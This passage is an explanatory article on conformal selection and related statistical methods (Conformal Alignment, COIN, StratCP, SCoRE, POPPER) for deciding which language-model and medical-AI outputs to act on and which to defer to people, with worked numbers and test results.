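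For each pair of sites that had tested the same hypothesis, the authors treated the outcomes at one site as unknown. They predicted that site's result from its participants' measured characteristics (such as age, sex, education, income and political views) and the other site's full data. They then checked whether a 95% prediction interval contained the result the site had reported.

Intervals that assumed no difference between sites contained it too rarely. So did intervals that corrected for the measured characteristics, which sometimes did even worse because they understated the remaining uncertainty. This is a reason for caution about any method that assumes covariate shift, including the weighted p-values for drug candidates. But the evidence comes from social science, where background characteristics often explain little of people's behavior, and a molecule's structure may explain much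 more of its activity.

The measured differences between sites still helped indicate how large the unexplained change in the effect might be. Jin and colleagues calculated how far the average of each characteristic differed between two sites, in standard deviations, and combined these numbers by taking the square root of the mean of their squares. If three characteristics differ by 0.04, 0.20 and 0.28, the combined shift is 0.20. The unexplained change in the effect, measured on a comparable scale, was usually smaller than the combined shift. It also tended to be larger between sites with larger measured differences.

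This leads to a simple interval for a new site:

corrected effect ± combined shift × s

where s is the standard deviation, at the original site, of the part of each participant's contribution to the effect estimate that the measured characteristics do not explain. If the corrected effect is 1.5 points, the combined shift 0.20 and s 4 points, the interval runs from 0.7 to 2.3. These intervals reached 95% coverage for most hypotheses. Intervals based on a worst-case assumption did too, but they were much wider. When the authors had results from the same sites on other hypotheses, they could use those to set the width and came close to the best intervals possible with this approach.

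They explain the pattern with a model in which many small accidental differences in recruitment and procedure disturb the measured and unmeasured characteristics about equally. This is plausible when laboratories are all trying to run the same study, but less so when they choose different populations on purpose. They therefore added a dataset of 13 deliberately varied groups and four hypotheses. The intervals still contained the results often enough but were wider than necessary.

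Unlike conformal prediction, the method has no proof that holds for arbitrary data, and it can fail badly if researchers control who takes part. If they recruited people so that the measured characteristics had the same averages at both sites, the combined shift would be zero and the interval would shrink to a single point, even if the two groups differed greatly in other ways. The authors suggest returning to worst-case assumptions in such cases.

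## When does she think an AI model's output can be trusted?

Jin applies the same reasoning to language models and medical AI as to shortlists of molecules. In her 2026 talk *Act or Defer*, she said that average accuracy alone doesn't justify acting on a medical foundation model's predictions when the stakes are high. The mistakes may be concentrated among the patients a doctor acts on, as they may be among shortlisted molecules.

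Jin picks out the outputs that are reliable enough to use, with a limit on the share of errors among them, and leaves the rest to people. Under *Research areas* on her website, she calls such rules "trust/defer policies". They apply to individual outputs, since a poor model can produce some that are safe to use and a very good one will still produce some that are not.

### Choosing which answers to use

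*Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) applies conformal selection to the outputs of foundation models. In the paper, an output is aligned if it has some desired property, which can vary with the context. A radiology report is aligned if it matches what an expert wrote about the same X-ray, and a trivia answer is aligned if it agrees with the answer key. Many AI researchers instead use "alignment" for whether a system pursues the goals its designers intended.

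The user needs reference cases, which are prompts that already have a trusted answer. The foundation model answers these prompts, and a scoring rule determines which of its answers are aligned. Gui and colleagues use part of the reference cases to train a second, much simpler model that predicts whether an answer is aligned. New prompts have no trusted answer, so this second model relies on signs of uncertainty. Most of these signs come from asking the foundation model the same question 20 times, since an answer is less likely to be right if the others disagree with it. The remaining reference cases serve as calibration data, and the rest of the procedure is conformal selection, where selecting a misaligned answer counts as an error.

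Conformal Alignment leaves the foundation model and its answers unchanged, whereas earlier methods changed the outputs. A method by Victor Quach and colleagues keeps generating answers to a prompt until at least one is very likely to be good, but the user still has to work out which one. Another, by Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto, removes doubtful claims from an answer, which can make it vague.

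In the main test, Jin and her coauthors used 8,000 TriviaQA questions and two language models from 2022 and 2023, OPT-13B and LLaMA-2-13B-chat, which are far weaker than current ones. About half of OPT's answers were wrong, compared with about a quarter of LLaMA-2's. In each of 500 repetitions, the method selected from the answers to 500 new questions. The false discovery rate (FDR), the average share of selected answers that are wrong, stayed within its target throughout. At a 5% target, the method selected about half of LLaMA-2's right answers but almost none of OPT's.

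Jin and her coauthors also tried a simpler rule. They prompted each language model to estimate the probability that its own answer was true, and accepted the answer if that probability met the target level, such as 95%. The models were overconfident, so this rule exceeded the error limit. It also accepted fewer of the correct answers.

A few hundred reference cases were enough for good results. Very few are not enough, because with n calibration cases no p-value can be smaller than 1/(n + 1). With m new prompts and a target FDR of q, the Benjamini-Hochberg rule therefore selects either nothing or at least m/(q(n + 1)) answers. Gui and colleagues used 30% of their reference cases for calibration. At that share, with 100 reference cases, 500 new prompts and a 5% target, the method has to select at least 323 answers or none. The minimum falls to 67 with 500 reference cases and to 17 with 2,000.

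### How many good answers are lost

About 75 of every 100 LLaMA-2 answers were right. With a 5% error target, even a perfect selection could include only those 75 and about four of the wrong ones, leaving people to handle the other 21. Kotte (2026) generalizes this in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* If a model is wrong at rate μ and the target is a lower rate α, any valid method must hold back at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of the outputs. Conformal Alignment held back far more. It found about half of the right answers, so it released about 40 of every 100 and left people with 60, more than half of which were right.

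In *COIN*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025) blame the Benjamini-Hochberg rule for such losses. Their method, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, looks for a cutoff on a measure of the model's uncertainty. For each possible cutoff, it counts the errors among the calibration answers that pass and uses them to calculate a 95% confidence upper limit on the true error rate. It then chooses the loosest cutoff whose limit is within the target. With the model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a set of common-sense questions and a 15% target, COIN kept 85% of the right answers, compared with 49% for Conformal Alignment.

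However, Wang and colleagues counted a run's power as zero whenever its error rate exceeded the target. Conformal Alignment guarantees only that the error rate meets the target on average, so many runs can exceed it even when the method works as intended. This way of counting probably explains much of the gap.

A guarantee that holds only on average is still a weakness for some users. A hospital might calibrate once and use the same reference cases for a year. If the model happened to do unusually well on those cases, the error rate could be above the target all year. Conformal Alignment's guarantee would allow this because lower error rates at other hospitals would offset it in the average. COIN is designed to limit the chance of such a bad calibration to 5%.

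Both methods also need reference cases that resemble the new ones. Kotte calibrated a related method, conformal risk control, on one dataset and applied it to another where the model was wrong more often than the target allowed. The method exceeded its error limit in 14 of 16 such transfers. A hospital that buys a new scanner or starts to treat a different group of patients may therefore need new reference cases. Jin and Candès's weights would help only if the change were a covariate shift.

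### What counts as a good output

The usefulness of the guarantee depends on how a good output is defined. In their second test, Gui and colleagues trained a small model to write reports on chest X-rays. They used the program CheXbert to turn each report into 14 labels, most of which record whether a particular finding is present. A report counted as aligned if at least 12 of the 14 labels matched those of a radiologist's report. The FDR again stayed within its target, but power was lower than in the trivia test.

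But a report that missed a patient's only abnormality could still match on 12 labels. If a hospital selected reports with a 5% target, at least 95% of them would be aligned on average, but fewer might be safe to use. Jin and her co-authors acknowledge that CheXbert's scores can differ from human judgements and suggest repeating the work with human labels.

Human labels can be wrong too. In *Robust Conformalized Selection with Noisy Responses*, Yu, Wei and Jing (2026) added errors to the calibration outcomes in simulations of conformal selection. When the recorded outcomes were too high on average, the FDR rose well above its target. When they were too low, the method lost much of its power. Errors that averaged out to zero did not push the FDR above its target, but they still reduced power by more than 20%. For AI outputs, this means that lenient graders are more dangerous than harsh ones.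 If graders pass bad reports, the calibration data will contain too few reports marked as bad, and new reports will look safer than they are. Yu and colleagues propose a correction whose guarantee holds in the limit of large samples.

### Acting on some patients and deferring others

Conformal Alignment identifies outputs a doctor can use but does not help with the others. Jin, Intae Moon and Marinka Zitnik developed StratCP in 2026 to handle both groups. According to Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer*, the method works on top of an existing medical foundation model without retraining it. It first selects patients for immediate action, such as a particular diagnosis, and keeps the FDR below a level the user chooses. The limit can apply to each diagnosis separately, so that a low error rate for a common disease does not hide a high one for a rare disease.

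For each remaining patient, StratCP gives a set of possible diagnoses that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95%. These patients are harder to diagnose than average, so StratCP uses JOMI's idea and calibrates the sets only on past patients whom the same rule would have deferred.

A doctor can also have StratCP give preference to diagnoses that belong together, such as neighbouring stages of diabetic eye disease or conditions that need the same follow-up. Ordinary sets are filled in order of probability and can combine unrelated diseases. The coverage guarantee still holds because StratCP calibrates the sets after reordering the diagnoses.

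Jin and her co-authors compared StratCP with standard conformal prediction, using a 5% limit on the false discovery rate (FDR), the share of errors among the patients selected for action. In a test with retinal images and 39 eye conditions, StratCP selected an average of 119.2 patients with an FDR of 4.8%, while the standard method selected 97.5 with an FDR of 4.0%, so StratCP gave about 20 more correct diagnoses. In another test, a model predicted from ordinary tissue slides whether a brain tumour had a mutation in an IDH gene, which doctors normally check with a molecular test. StratCP's FDR was 4.6%, while the standard method's was 9.6%, almost twice the limit.

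The difference was largest for predictions of survival in patients with glioma, a type of brain tumour. StratCP selected an average of 36.6 patients as likely to live at least 18 months, compared with 2.1 for standard conformal selection. The prediction was right for 95.4% of the patients StratCP selected, compared with 77.7% of those selected by a cutoff on the model's own scores.

A second paper, *Act or Defer*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, applied StratCP to models trained on health records. The tasks included predicting how long patients would stay in hospital and who would receive a new diagnosis of pancreatic cancer. StratCP again kept the error rates within their limits, and its advantage over other methods was largest for the rarer and more serious outcomes.

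These tests measure agreement with known diagnoses and outcomes, but not whether patients do better when doctors use StratCP. That would also depend on what doctors do with a set of three possible diagnoses. The potential saving is clearer, because each tumour that a doctor can classify from a tissue slide alone may need no molecular test.

### When some errors cost more than others

The FDR treats all errors alike, although a report that misses a collapsed lung is worse than one with a small slip. In *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, the subject of her Michigan State talk, Bai and Jin let the user assign each output a cost between 0 and 1. Their method, SCoRE, can limit either of two averages:

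- **Marginal deployment risk:** the expected total cost of the outputs used, divided by the number of all cases, including those where nobody used the output
- **Selective deployment risk:** the expected cost per output used, counted as zero if there are none

If a hospital uses 10 of 100 reports and each has a loss of 0.5, the first measure is 0.05 and the second is 0.5. The first suits a hospital with a fixed limit on total loss, which may accept a few risky reports as long as it stays under that limit. The second is better for a hospital that wants the reports it uses to be good. If every loss is either 0 or 1, the second measure is the FDR.

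To limit the first measure, the user trains a model to predict the cost of each output and accepts a new output if

(1 + total cost of the calibration outputs with a predicted cost no higher than the new one's) / (n + 1) ≤ target

where n is the number of calibration outputs. The 1 stands for the new output itself, whose cost is unknown and could be as high as 1. With 99 calibration reports and a target of 0.05, the hospital accepts a new report if the calibration reports that looked at least as safe had a total cost of 4 or less. When all costs are 0 or 1, the left-hand side is the conformal p-value.

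To limit the second measure, Bai and Jin use e-values, which, unlike p-values, are stronger evidence when they are larger. They calculate an e-value for each new output so that the e-value multiplied by the output's unknown risk is at most 1 on average. This means a high e-value can only rarely occur with a high risk. They then use a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg rule to set the minimum e-value for trusting an output.

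The authors tested SCoRE on reports from the same X-ray model. They gave each report an error score, a weighted sum of the findings it had missed and wrongly included. With only 100 reports for calibration and 200 to choose from, SCoRE kept both measures within their targets, on average over 100 repetitions, and still selected a useful number of reports. They also tried to favour reports with more definite and correct findings by ranking them on predicted error score relative to predicted value, but this made no significant difference. The error scores still came from CheXbert's labels, so using a graded score does not remove the doubts about that program.

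### When AI agents test hypotheses

In all of these methods, people supply the reference answers, but an untested scientific hypothesis has none. In *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) built POPPER, a system in which AI agents test hypotheses on existing data. They named it after Karl Popper, the philosopher who argued that scientists should try to refute their theories.

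In POPPER, one agent takes a hypothesis, such as "gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2", and proposes a measurable result that should hold if the hypothesis is true. It sees only the names and descriptions of the data tables, so it cannot pick a test by checking which ones the data favour. A separate language model checks whether the test is relevant. A second agent writes and runs the code and reports a p-value. POPPER converts each p-value into an e-value, multiplies the e-values and accepts the hypothesis if the product reaches 10.

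In the ZAP70 example, the first test had a p-value of 1, which gave an e-value of 0.5. The second had a p-value of 0.0088 and an e-value of about 5.3, so the product of the two e-values was 2.7. After two more rounds the product was 30.8, and POPPER accepted the hypothesis. If a hypothesis is false and the tests are valid, each new e-value averages at most 1, whatever the earlier results were. The product then also averages at most 1, so it reaches 10 at most 10% of the time. This is true even though POPPER decides after each test whether to continue, which would invalidate many older ways of combining p-values.

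Jin and her coauthors tested POPPER with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on three sets of hypotheses from biology, economics and other fields. They created false hypotheses by shuffling the data to remove any real relationship. POPPER accepted 8% to 10% of the false hypotheses and 58% to 64% of the true ones. When they combined the p-values with Ronald Fisher's standard method instead, the system accepted 17% to 31% of the false ones. On one of the sets, nine computational biologists took almost ten times as long as POPPER and did about as well, although nine people are too few to show small differences.

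Unlike conformal guarantees, the 10% limit depends on the agents' competence. With the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, POPPER accepted 23% of the false hypotheses in one set and 78% in another. An irrelevant test can also produce strong evidence for a false claim, and removing the relevance check raised false acceptances to as much as 34%. The check itself passed slightly too many tests, rating 85% of a sample as strongly implied by the hypothesis, compared with 77% for human reviewers. Among the failures analyzed, the most common cause was a misinterpreted p-value, at 36%.

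The proof also assumes that the agents' training is independent of the data they analyse. This is hard to guarantee for public datasets, because a language model may have been trained on papers about them and could use that information to propose tests that are likely to succeed. The experiments with shuffled data could not reveal this problem, since shuffling removes the patterns those papers describe.

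Even with a perfect 10% limit, false hypotheses could far outnumber true ones among those accepted if true hypotheses were as rare as active molecules in the HIV data. Huang and colleagues suggest controlling the FDR as a future extension.
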